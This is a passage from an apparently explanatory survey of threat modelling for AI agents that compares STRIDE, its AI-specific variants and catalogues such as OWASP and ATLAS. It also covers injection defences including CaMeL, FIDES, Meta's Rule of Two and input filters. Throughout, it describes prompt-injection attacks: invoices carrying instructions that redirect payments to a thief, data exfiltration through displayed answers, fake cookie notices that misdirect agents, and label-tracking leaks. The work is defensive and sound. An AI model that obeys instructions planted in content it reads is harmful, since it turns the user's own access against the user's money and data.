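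One reasonable way to divide the cases is by whether a developer could state and test a rule that the software should have enforced. The Teams service in EchoLeak should not have fetched an attacker's address, and in the macOS Terminal case, software should have made escape codes harmless. These are ordinary vulnerabilities that vendors can patch. The model's remaining tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources is better reported as a rate, together with the test, the number of attempts and the date.

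This division gives vendors an excuse to describe a missing safeguard as an unavoidable property of the model. In the GitHub case, the server's code worked correctly and the model behaved as models sometimes do, but a rule limiting each session to one repository would have stopped the leak. Whether the lack of that rule was a vulnerability depends on whether anyone had a duty to provide it, which can't be determined from an attack's success rate.

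## What existing security frameworks catch and what they miss

Many writers on AI security claim that traditional frameworks miss these threats. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that STRIDE was built for deterministic software, whereas a language model's behaviour varies and its input mixes data with instructions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) argues more broadly that most existing frameworks assume deterministic control flow, bounded trust boundaries, stateless execution and identifiable hostile inputs.

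At least one of these assumptions, stateless execution, doesn't apply to STRIDE. Stateless execution means that a program keeps nothing from one request to the next, but every STRIDE diagram has a symbol for stored data. It is fairer to criticize STRIDE for the other three, although they affect different stages of the work.

A security framework can miss a threat in three ways. It may have no category for the threat. It may have a suitable category but nothing that prompts an analyst to think of the threat. Or analysts may find the threat but have no countermeasure that closes it. Adding a category to STRIDE would fix only the first problem.

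### STRIDE applied to the office assistant

A simple diagram of the office assistant has three interactors (the employee, outside correspondents and the bank), two processes (the agent's software and the language model) and three data stores (the mailbox, the company's files and the saved notes). Thirteen data flows connect them, counting each direction separately and assuming that the assistant can read the files but not change them. Under Hernan and colleagues' rules, the number of questions is:

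3 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 13 × 3 = 66

That is slightly more than twice as many as for the web shop. The table gives some of the answers.

| Element | What a team would readily find | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A thief logs in with her password, or she denies having requested a payment. | The log shows a payment from her assistant, but not whether she or an email caused it. |
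| Outside correspondent | A thief imitates the supplier's address. | A correspondent uses her own address and writes instructions to the assistant. |
| Mail coming in | Someone alters an invoice on its way or floods the mailbox. | An invoice arrives unaltered, with an instruction in it. |
| Company files | An intruder changes a contract or copies the payroll. | The assistant makes a permitted search for a stranger's benefit. |
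| Saved notes | An intruder edits the notes. | The assistant saves a false note itself, as it is allowed to. |
| Language model | Someone replaces the model or overloads it. | Trusted and untrusted text reach the model together. |
| Payment request to the bank | Someone changes the amount on its way. | The request is genuine, but the account belongs to a thief. |

The threats in the middle column matter as much for an agent as for any other software, because an attacker who has the employee's password doesn't need prompt injection.

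In the last row, a permitted flow serves a harmful purpose. Nobody tampers with the payment request, the bank correctly identifies the sender, and the assistant has permission to pay. An analyst who checks only these points will conclude that the flow is safe. STRIDE does cover elevation of privilege in the agent's software, and an experienced analyst could recognize that a stranger gains the power to make payments by writing an email, but a less experienced one might look for an account with the wrong permissions and find none.

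The row for the language model is harder to fix because the trust boundary is inside the prompt. The agent's software and the model both belong to the company's system, so a team might draw no boundary between them. But the arrow from the software to the model carries both the IT department's instructions and a stranger's email. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* that analysts using STRIDE generally trust the components inside a boundary and don't analyse them directly. They put a boundary around the model itself, so that everything going in or out of it is suspect. This is an improvement, but it doesn't record who wrote which words. A team could draw a separate arrow for each source, but the software would still join the text before the model received it.

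The table doesn't cover harm without an attacker. If the assistant overpays because it has misread a contract, none of the six threat types clearly applies. A company that relies on STRIDE alone will have nobody checking for such mistakes, though it could fairly be said that STRIDE is a security checklist and was never meant to catch them.

### Whether injection needs its own category

People who have tried to fit prompt injection into STRIDE have, between them, put it in four of the six categories. In an early article, the security company Sophos matched it to spoofing and information disclosure, and also listed it under tampering in a table. Nagaraja and Bahsi file indirect injection under tampering. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) treats it as a form of elevation of privilege.

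Analysts can find the attack despite this disagreement, because one malicious email can corrupt the assistant's input, give a stranger the employee's powers and disclose her files, and any one of these effects can lead them to it. But the disagreement makes threat models harder to compare, since two teams can record the same attack under different categories.

Sophos's article makes an argument but doesn't test it. It was written while OWASP was still drafting its first list of risks for language models, so it barely covers agents that have memory and make payments. But it shows that security engineers could describe injection in STRIDE's terms early on. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, also keeps STRIDE's six threat types, adapting their meanings and adding OWASP's categories where they apply.

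Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz reinterpret the types more drastically:

| STRIDE | STRIDE-AI | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service claims to offer free GPT-4 access and records users' private code. |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants a backdoor in training data. |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Someone disables the logs that would explain a harmful output. |
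| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated questions to a medical model reveal patients' data. |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially made inputs use as much energy and time as possible. |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets a model to produce content its safety training forbids. |

These are useful examples of attacks on models, but poor substitutes for the original types. A team that used only the new meanings could overlook an invoice altered in transit. "Alignment bypass" is also a misleading name for indirect injection, because the injected instructions are often only for ordinary office tasks.

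*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six threat types and adds a seventh, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and attacks on a model's reasoning. It also automates the analysis by having several models that can read images each examine a diagram and list threats. Another language model then combines the lists.

The evidence for ASTRIDE is weak. The researchers trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 diagrams that software had generated and labelled. They report how the training error fell and show a few outputs from before and after training. One model initially found only a prompt injection in an example system, and after training it also found context poisoning and an unsafe tool call. The paper claims a significant improvement in accuracy but gives no accuracy figures and doesn't compare the system with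 ordinary STRIDE. It also acknowledges signs of overfitting, which means a model has learned its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones.

The seventh category also differs from the other six because "A" describes the technology under attack, while each of the original types violates a security property, such as confidentiality. An injection that leaks a file therefore belongs under both "A" and "I". A second 2025 framework, *Securing Agentic AI*, handles this overlap better by giving each threat one label from STRIDE, to show what the company stands to lose, and another from its own list of five weak areas in agents, to show where to look for the weakness.

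The weakest argument against STRIDE is therefore that it lacks a category for injection. Injection fits fairly easily under both tampering and elevation of privilege. A separate letter may still help by reminding analysts to look for it.

### What makes a team look

Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors, looks up health records and consults outside services. Their diagram has five outside entities, 33 data flows, seven processes and four data stores, which gives more than 160 pairs of elements and threat types. The threats they found include both direct and indirect prompt injection. For example, an attacker could change what an outside medical knowledge base returns, and the assistant could then give a patient bad advice.

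This is weaker evidence for STRIDE than it first appears, because the researchers also used a catalogue of attacks that combined MITRE's ATLAS, two entries from OWASP's list for language models, and conventional attacks. They say they identified the threats mainly from this catalogue, which already included prompt injection. The study therefore shows that STRIDE can organise such threats, but not that its six threat types would have led anyone to them.

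The researchers give different accounts of whether the catalogue or the STRIDE analysis came first. In the first paper, they say they needed the catalogue before they could look for threats. In their later paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, they say they built the catalogue from the results of the STRIDE analysis, which would give STRIDE more of the credit. The first account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and explains where each group of attacks came from.

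Unlike a catalogue, the element-by-element analysis could show where in the system injection threats arise and which team would have to deal with them. The researchers found these threats both in the flow from the user to the web application, where security staff could filter the input, and in the model itself, which machine-learning staff could train to resist. The study was limited in that it assumed the model's outputs were trustworthy, to keep hallucination (confident false answers) out of scope, and printed the analysis of only one element of each kind.

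Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, provide better evidence on what makes a team look. They applied three methods to a real system at a small company. It reads customers' emails and attachments, checks them and writes market reports, with language models doing part of the work. All three methods were designed for AI, but they came with different lists of threats:

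- **AI-as-a-Service** groups the system's assets and gives a STRIDE-based list of threats for each group, plus older attacks on machine learning.
- **ADMIn** lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs, including prompt injection.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool that draws on ATLAS and another OWASP catalogue.

The researchers compared the results with OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which applied to the system. The STRIDE-based method covered three of the nine: sensitive information disclosure, poisoning and excessive resource use. The other two methods covered the same three and also found prompt injection in all four processes examined.

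Analyses of the same system gave different results depending on whether the method's list mentioned injection. This supports the view that people miss injection mainly because nothing reminds them to look for it. The company's developers gave similar evidence in a survey, where one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", even though their own diagram showed that the system they had built reads email from outsiders.

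This result calls for some caution because the researchers deliberately counted only clear matches. The STRIDE-based list includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an outside input to change how a model behaves. That nearly describes prompt injection, and a more generous reader might have counted it. The researchers also studied only one system, did not test ordinary STRIDE, and surveyed only seven people, who had read a report on the methods but had not used them.

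None of the three methods identified excessive agency, even though two of them used catalogues made for AI. They also didn't identify supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe output handling, system message leaks or misinformation. Some of these omissions may be correct, since the paper doesn't establish that the company's models had more power than they needed. But attack catalogues are poorly suited to finding excessive agency, because it can exist without an attacker.

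Least privilege covers excessive agency and is part of ordinary security practice, but it isn't one of STRIDE's six threat types. A team that follows the whole practice should ask why the assistant can read the payroll, but one that only fills in the STRIDE checklist may never ask, because using access the company has already granted doesn't count as elevation of privilege.

### Threats that teams find but cannot close

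Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a chatbot, built on Meta's Llama-3-8B, that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customer emails. They identified the emails as a likely route for injection, wrote 50 attacks of five kinds and ran each one three times. Without defences, 80% succeeded. After they removed markup from retrieved documents, put markers around each email and strengthened the system message, the rate fell to 15%.

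The percentages must be rounded, since 15% of 150 runs would be 22.5 successes. More importantly, the experiment tested the defences, which closely resemble spotlighting, and not the new version of STRIDE. Any method that led the team to protect the emails would have produced the same improvement. The attacks also came from a fixed set, and earlier tests of similar defences suggest that an attacker who adapted would succeed more often.

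Even so, the remaining 15% illustrates the best-supported part of the claim. The researchers found the threat, rated it "critical", applied sensible countermeasures and still rated the risk "medium" afterward. They say no current mitigation fully eliminates prompt injection.

Infosecurity Magazine's objection about probability applies here. A team can ask who can write to the assistant's mailbox and what the assistant is allowed to pay even if the model isn't deterministic. Randomness becomes a serious problem when the team tests a countermeasure and has to decide whether it is good enough.

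Traditional security practice has always included threats that nobody could eliminate. A large enough flood of traffic can overwhelm almost any online store, and STRIDE has included denial of service from the start. Engineers add capacity, limit the number of requests and accept the remaining risk. An agent's developers can treat prompt injection similarly, although they may be used to thinking of input attacks as fixable bugs because SQL injection was one.

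Nagaraja and Bahsi's later paper offers a way to choose between partial countermeasures. STRIDE produces a list of separate threats, while an attack usually needs several steps. The researchers therefore join the threats into trees. At the top is something the attacker wants, such as patients' records, and below it are the ways to get there. A path has a foothold *P*, such as a stolen account, followed by an attack *V*, such as an injection. Each gets a score *E* for how easy it is, based on the CVSS standard, and the path is only as easy as its harder step:

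*E*(path) = min(*E*(*P*), *E*(*V*))

In the healthcare system, an easy injection scores 3.89, the highest possible value. Guardrails that make the injection more complex reduce the score to 2.22, and adding a requirement for a person's approval reduces it to 1.62. The hospital can also reduce the path's score to 1.62 without changing the injection step, by protecting every foothold with measures such as stronger logins.

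The second option wouldn't work for the office assistant, because anyone can email it and an attacker needs no stolen account. *E*(*P*) stays at 3.89 whatever the company does about passwords, so the path's score depends only on *E*(*V*). The formula has an advantage over a plain list of threats because it shows that a good defence in one system can be useless in another.

The scores are rough, because CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity and leaves out success rates. Most of the paths in the paper scored about 7.5 out of 10 before any defences were applied, once the researchers had included the harm done. They advise readers to use the scores to compare defences and not to assume that equal scores mean equal risks. The study was a desk exercise, and nobody tested the ranking by attacking a working hospital system.

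### What the newer schemes add

Infosecurity Magazine sorts some of the newer schemes by the four basic questions of threat modelling. It assigns MAESTRO to "what are we working on?", ATLAS and OWASP's lists to "what can go wrong?", a collection of countermeasures called AIDEFEND to "what will we do about it?", and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, to "did we do a good enough job?" STRIDE also addresses what can go wrong, so it is unfair to criticise it for lacking countermeasures and then replace it with a catalogue that lacks them too.

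MITRE's ATT&CK catalogues how attackers behave against computer systems in general. ATLAS does the same for AI, with a table of attackers' aims and the techniques they use to achieve them. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls ATLAS one of the most comprehensive catalogues of its kind, but finds gaps in its coverage of agents and of attacks through images and other media. It adds that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and doesn't prescribe controls. Relying on documented attacks does keep out purely theoretical threats. Cisco was also presenting its own framework, and MITRE may have filled some of the gaps since.

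Analysts using MAESTRO divide an agent system into seven layers and look for threats in each. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes MAESTRO as building on STRIDE and two other established methods, PASTA and LINDDUN, which suggests that even its supporters see it as an extension of traditional practice.

OWASP now has two relevant lists, one for language-model applications and one for agents. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the new edition of the first list has more links to the second, as well as to NIST's work, ATLAS and CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. With these links, a team can start from "excessive agency" on one list and find the related attacks and weaknesses on the others, without having to choose a single scheme.

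| Scheme | What it is | What it adds for the office assistant | What the team still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Catalogue of attacks on computer systems | Ways to steal a password or take over a colleague's computer | How an attacker could steer the model |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attacks on AI systems | Prompt injection and poisoning, with documented cases | Which controls to use |
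| CWE | Catalogue of software weaknesses | A standard label for flaws such as EchoLeak's missed link format | How several weaknesses combine |
| OWASP list for language-model applications (2026) | Ten ranked risks | A reminder to check for excessive agency | Where each risk occurs in its own system |
| OWASP list for agents (December 2025) | Ten risks specific to agents | Separate entries for tool misuse, abuse of privileges and misplaced human trust | Which actions need limits, and how strict |
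| MAESTRO | Seven-layer description of an agent system | A way to divide the system before looking for threats | Which layers matter most |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025 edition) | Taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Common terms for security and machine-learning staff | What the assistant's tools could do |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance on managing AI risks | Regular review after launch, including risks other than attacks | Specific technical measures |
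| ETSI TS 104 223 | European baseline security requirements for AI | Requirements that a buyer or auditor can check | Threats particular to this assistant |

NIST's work on agents is less developed than its general taxonomy. NIST's CAISI has shown how to test agents against attacks written for those agents. NIST has also asked the public for information on agent security, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote their paper in response.

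To estimate how much 16 security frameworks cover, researchers had a language model propose about 1,700 threats to multi-agent systems, reduced these to 193, and scored each framework on every threat. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, at 65.3%. Non-determinism was the least covered of the nine threat groups, averaging 1.231 on a three-point scale across all the frameworks.

The leading framework's 65.3% probably overstates its coverage. It seems to contradict the paper's finding that no framework covers a majority of any group of threats. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. A framework that covered nothing would then get 33%, and the leader would have about 48% of the points available above that minimum.

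The choice of threats also put older frameworks at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to explain how each threat differed from known risks to single AI models, so that it wouldn't repeat what NIST had already published. A framework that covered those known risks well got no credit for it. One certified professional did the initial review of the threats, so some of the 193 may be unimportant in practice. The ranking gives some support for starting with OWASP's work on agents, but the percentages are a poor measure of how safe any of the frameworks would make a company.

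For the office assistant, a team could keep its STRIDE diagram, add OWASP's two lists as reminders and look up the details in ATLAS. That would cover most of what a novice might overlook, but the assistant would still sometimes follow instructions from a stranger. OWASP's newest addition, the Agent Control Standard, is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to rules that software enforces while an agent is running.

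## Limits enforced outside the model

David C advises designers to limit the damage of an injection with deterministic safeguards. These are rules, such as a daily cap on payments, that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. He wants designers to focus more on these than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorized to take. The software also has to check whose text led to the action.

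David C takes a rule from Willison and Bista that lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. This rule would stop an assistant from paying any invoice it had read. Willison (2023) had already proposed a way to avoid this problem in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, by dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the outside text, which the privileged model never sees. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a name, such as "summary 1", and ordinary software fills in the text when a tool needs it.

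In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding a flaw in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

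### Paying an invoice with CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL to close this gap. Suppose the office assistant ran on CaMeL and an employee told it to pay the invoice from a supplier, Miller Print.

The privileged model, or planner, sees only her request and the list of tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In outline, the program might be:

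```
mail    = find_latest_invoice("Miller Print")
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total?", mail)
account = ask_reader("Which account should we pay?", mail)
pay(account, amount)
```

No model has read the invoice yet, so nothing in it can affect which tools the program calls or in what order.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it as `mail` without showing it to the planner. For the next two lines, it passes the email to the quarantined model, or reader, which returns an amount and an account number. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the employee's other invoices, the reader can't follow it, and no line of the program sends mail. But an injection could still make the reader return a wrong answer, such as a thief's account number, and so could a fake invoice with no instructions in it.

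The interpreter therefore attaches a label to every value that records where the value came from and who may read it. The email came from outside the company, so the interpreter labels `amount` and `account` as outside data. The reader can't remove these labels, because it only produces text and the interpreter stores the labels separately.

Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the payment against the company's policy. The policy might allow payments based on outside data only if the account is on the finance department's list of suppliers and the amount is within the contract. The email can't add an account to that list, however persuasive it is. If either condition isn't met, the software asks the employee.

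Much of the protection against this theft comes from the list, and a company could check payments against one without using CaMeL. CaMeL separates planning from reading, which protects against other actions a malicious invoice might trigger, such as a search for confidential contracts or an email to a stranger, without anyone having to anticipate each one.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge one limitation, that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. They also worry that users will tire of approving exceptions. Willison is enthusiastic about the design, but says that relying on users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", because he finds it hard himself after two decades in application security.

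### How labels combine

The method of tracking data with labels is called information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in FIDES, a system from Microsoft that resembles CaMeL. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which lists who could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, it works out the new labels as follows:

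writers(*x* + *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a quote, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the summary.

The software can then apply two rules before each tool call. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if everything that influenced it came from trusted sources. The second allows a message to go out only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it, which would stop the assistant from replying to the printer with its rivals' prices.

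These rules apply only where the software checks them. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answer to its user as harmless by default, so they check tool calls but not answers. EchoLeak sent data out when Copilot displayed an answer, so a system exposed to that kind of attack would also have to check answers. Costa and colleagues say their design allows this.

Labels also tend to spread, because any part of the context window might influence a model's output. The software therefore has to give the output the strictest combination of all the labels in the window. After the planner reads one email from a stranger, everything it produces in that session counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables the planner can't see, as CaMeL does.

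FIDES can also restrict the form of the reader's answer. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to check her mail and add a meeting to her calendar if somebody has requested one. The planner needs to know whether there is a request but doesn't need to read the mail. If the software only accepts "yes" or "no" from the reader, an attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The company may decide that the planner can safely see an answer this short.

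### What the limits cost

CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on its policy checks, which are meant to block attacks, halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

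| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent made it nearly useless on Slack tasks, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. Many of the banking tasks that still failed were ones the policy is meant to block. They ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids if an outsider could have written the file.

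The researchers reported zero successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but AgentDojo's own scoring counted three. They reached zero by excluding attacks that the scoring had misjudged, but also attacks that their policy permitted and attacks that only changed the wording of a text. They had also labelled data as untrusted wherever AgentDojo plants attacks, and a real company wouldn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The result is good evidence that the software enforced its policy, but weaker evidence that the policy would prevent all harm.

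*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons exaggerate how much usefulness is lost. Many real agents ask a person to approve every action with serious consequences, so a fairer measure is how many tasks an agent finishes without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that had to ask before every such action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking, and FIDES finished 50.1%. The paper's own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%, because it tells the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner can plan around them.

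PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole email. If the email contains a to-do list with ten items, she approves it once instead of approving ten actions. But if she overlooks an eleventh item that an attacker added, she has vouched for that too. The study assumed that people would stop every harmful action, but approval fatigue makes this doubtful.

These limits may reduce task completion less as models improve. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that its limits lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and software simulated a person's approvals. That system enforces different rules from FIDES, so the figures are not directly comparable.

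These limits reduce performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete plan without seeing the screen, including what to do if a page looked different than expected. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

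### Whether the limits hold when the model fails

AgentDojo's attacks are no longer a hard test. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tried resisted all 105 Slack attacks even with no policy enforced. To evaluate the limits, the researchers had to force the part of the agent that had read the attack to follow the attacker's instructions. This is a better test of a safeguard meant to work when the model has been fooled.

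*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares how well two kinds of defence withstand attackers who adapt, those inside the model's input or training and those that check actions from outside. It cites Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against the first kind. In the paper's own test, an adaptive attack on one outside defence succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attack. The paper's own results are preliminary, come from only three repetitions and don't cover CaMeL. But they fit the reasoning behind outside limits, which is that rewording an attack doesn't help it get past a rule that doesn't depend on wording.

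### Simpler designs and what they give up

A company can apply the same principle with a simpler system than CaMeL. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees, and ask which narrower agents could. They conclude that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. They describe six ways to prevent this, which the table applies to the office assistant.

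| Pattern | How it works | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model matches the request to one of a few fixed actions and never sees the result. | Requests that the developers didn't foresee, and any follow-up based on the result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any mail. | The ability to change course after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. | Tasks that don't divide into separate files and short answers |
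| Dual LLM | A planner with tools never sees what the reader without tools has read. | Decisions that depend on the full text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL. | Tasks whose steps the model can't work out in advance |
| Context-minimization | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query. | Answers that depend on how the user phrased the request |

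Context-minimization is meant to defend against attacks in the user's own message, such as text copied from a malicious website. The other defenses mainly protect against attacks in content the agent reads later.

An attacker can still do some harm when the list of tools is fixed. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send the email. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text. An assistant whose plan allows it only to find and move files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive. The software has to restrict the details of each call as well as the choice of tool.

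Some requests don't fit any of the patterns well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who tells her assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. Because the email is meant to determine what the assistant looks for, an attacker can ask for a little more than the user would have given. An injection can also hide the extra information in the reply using invisible characters, so asking the user to check it may not help.

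### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a rule they can apply without redesigning the agent. In any one session, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because changing things includes deleting files and making payments. An agent that needs all three properties must have a person's approval or some other reliable check.

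The office assistant has all three, so the company has to restrict one of them. If the assistant reads mail only from approved senders, it can't process an invoice from a new supplier. If it has no access to private data or the bank, it can't check a contract or pay anyone. If it can only draft replies and prepare payments, an employee has to release them. This last option preserves the most useful work but depends on the employee paying attention.

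Software could also apply the rule during the session. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a policy that lets an agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once both untrusted input and sensitive data have entered the agent's context window. The policy stopped all five attacks tested, which had all succeeded when the only protection was a prompt telling the model not to leak data. The test was very small, but it compares enforcing a rule in software with only telling the model to follow one.

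Meta says the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of injection and doesn't replace least privilege. For example, an agent with no private data could still send spam. Meta also admits that the rule is a poor fit for agents that work in the background, where nobody is available to approve anything.

### What gets past the limits

An injection can falsify an answer without causing the assistant to make a forbidden tool call or send data to an outsider. For example, when an employee asks for a summary of an invoice, an injection can make the reader report a total of 500 euros instead of 900, which the assistant then passes on. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the reader can produce false results, and suggest requiring trusted data in tool calls where this matters. That could protect a payment, but a summary of a stranger's email has to contain the stranger's data. The software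 can at most show the employee where the figure came from.

The rules also fail when a source has the wrong label, as when an attacker sends instructions from a coworker's hijacked account. Chang and colleagues say such cases still need a classifier that judges the text itself. Labelling coworkers' mail as untrusted would fix this, but the assistant would have to ask for approval far more often. CaMeL and FIDES also assume the tools are trustworthy, so Kolluri and colleagues exclude malicious instructions in a tool's description from their threat model.

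A rule already stored in memory also bypasses the limits if the saved note has lost its label. Chang and colleagues think separate memory controls should handle this, and they don't consider it a flaw in information-flow control.

False observations can also misdirect an agent that follows a fixed plan. Foerster and colleagues built a fake cookie notice into an advertisement. The agent's plan included closing any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click could log in to a website or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

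Finally, the tracking software can have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe one in CaMeL. In a simplified version, a program starts with a public note that says "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the note, so the software doesn't mark it as secret. The program can then send the note out and reveal that the customer is rich.

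They also point out that CaMeL runs in a loop that retries after a failure. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret through whether the policy blocks it, so twenty attempts would be enough to find any balance up to about a million euros. These gaps show that an implementation can be flawed even when its principle is sound, but they are not easy to exploit, because an attacker would probably first have to influence the planner's program.

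The researchers' own system has machine-checked proofs that its labels follow the data. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs cover how the software enforces a policy, but somebody still has to choose a policy that forbids the right things.

### Filters and logs

An input filter is meant to detect an attack before the model reads it. It requires no change to the agent and doesn't restrict what the agent can do. But it has to classify text by its meaning, which is harder than comparing numbers, as a payment limit does. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack.

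Filters that use a language model are more flexible but can be fooled too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop that uses a classifier to reject questions on other subjects. A customer can put a question about sofas and an unrelated request in the same message, which the classifier can only accept or reject as a whole. Filters can also miss instructions that are encoded or split between documents.

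Filters are still worth having where limits don't help, such as with the false total or the hijacked colleague's account. They also force an attacker to fool both the filter and the agent. But if the assistant handles 400 messages a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, four honest messages go missing every day. It makes more sense to use a filter to reduce the number of attacks than to justify giving an agent more power.

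Logging helps the company notice attacks that get through, and sometimes attacks that are still being prepared. David C recommends recording enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. He singles out failed calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. If the software blocks a payment to an unknown account, the company learns of the attempt and can look for the same email in other employees' mailboxes.

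A single blocked call is weak evidence of an attack, because legitimate tasks also produce blocked calls. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, which involved no attacks, agents that failed a task often tried the same forbidden action repeatedly. It would be much more suspicious if several employees' assistants tried to pay the same unknown account.

If these logs stored the label on each account number, an investigator could tell whether the number came from the employee or from an email. Logs this detailed contain much of the company's private correspondence, so the company has to restrict access to them, including the assistant's.

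## A worked threat model for a conversational agent

People already use agents much like the office assistant. In *Agentic Email*, Fowler (2026) reports hearing of people who let an agent read all their mail, draft some replies for approval and send others by itself. Suppose a company wants to introduce the assistant, including its ability to make payments, and asks its staff to build a threat model first.

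They could start from three documents. Microsoft published guidance on threat modelling for AI in February 2026, and its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme, has a shorter page on the same subject. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) is an earlier analysis from the security company NCC Group.

Microsoft and Brauchler disagree about how much is new. Microsoft says AI breaks many of the assumptions behind threat modelling, so teams have to adapt the method. Brauchler concludes that AI systems "do not necessarily require novel security practices". For the office assistant, he is mostly right about the safeguards, which are access controls, spending limits and logs. But the analysis does have to change, as Microsoft says, because a team that looks only at code paths won't ask who can write to the context window.

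### What the company has to protect

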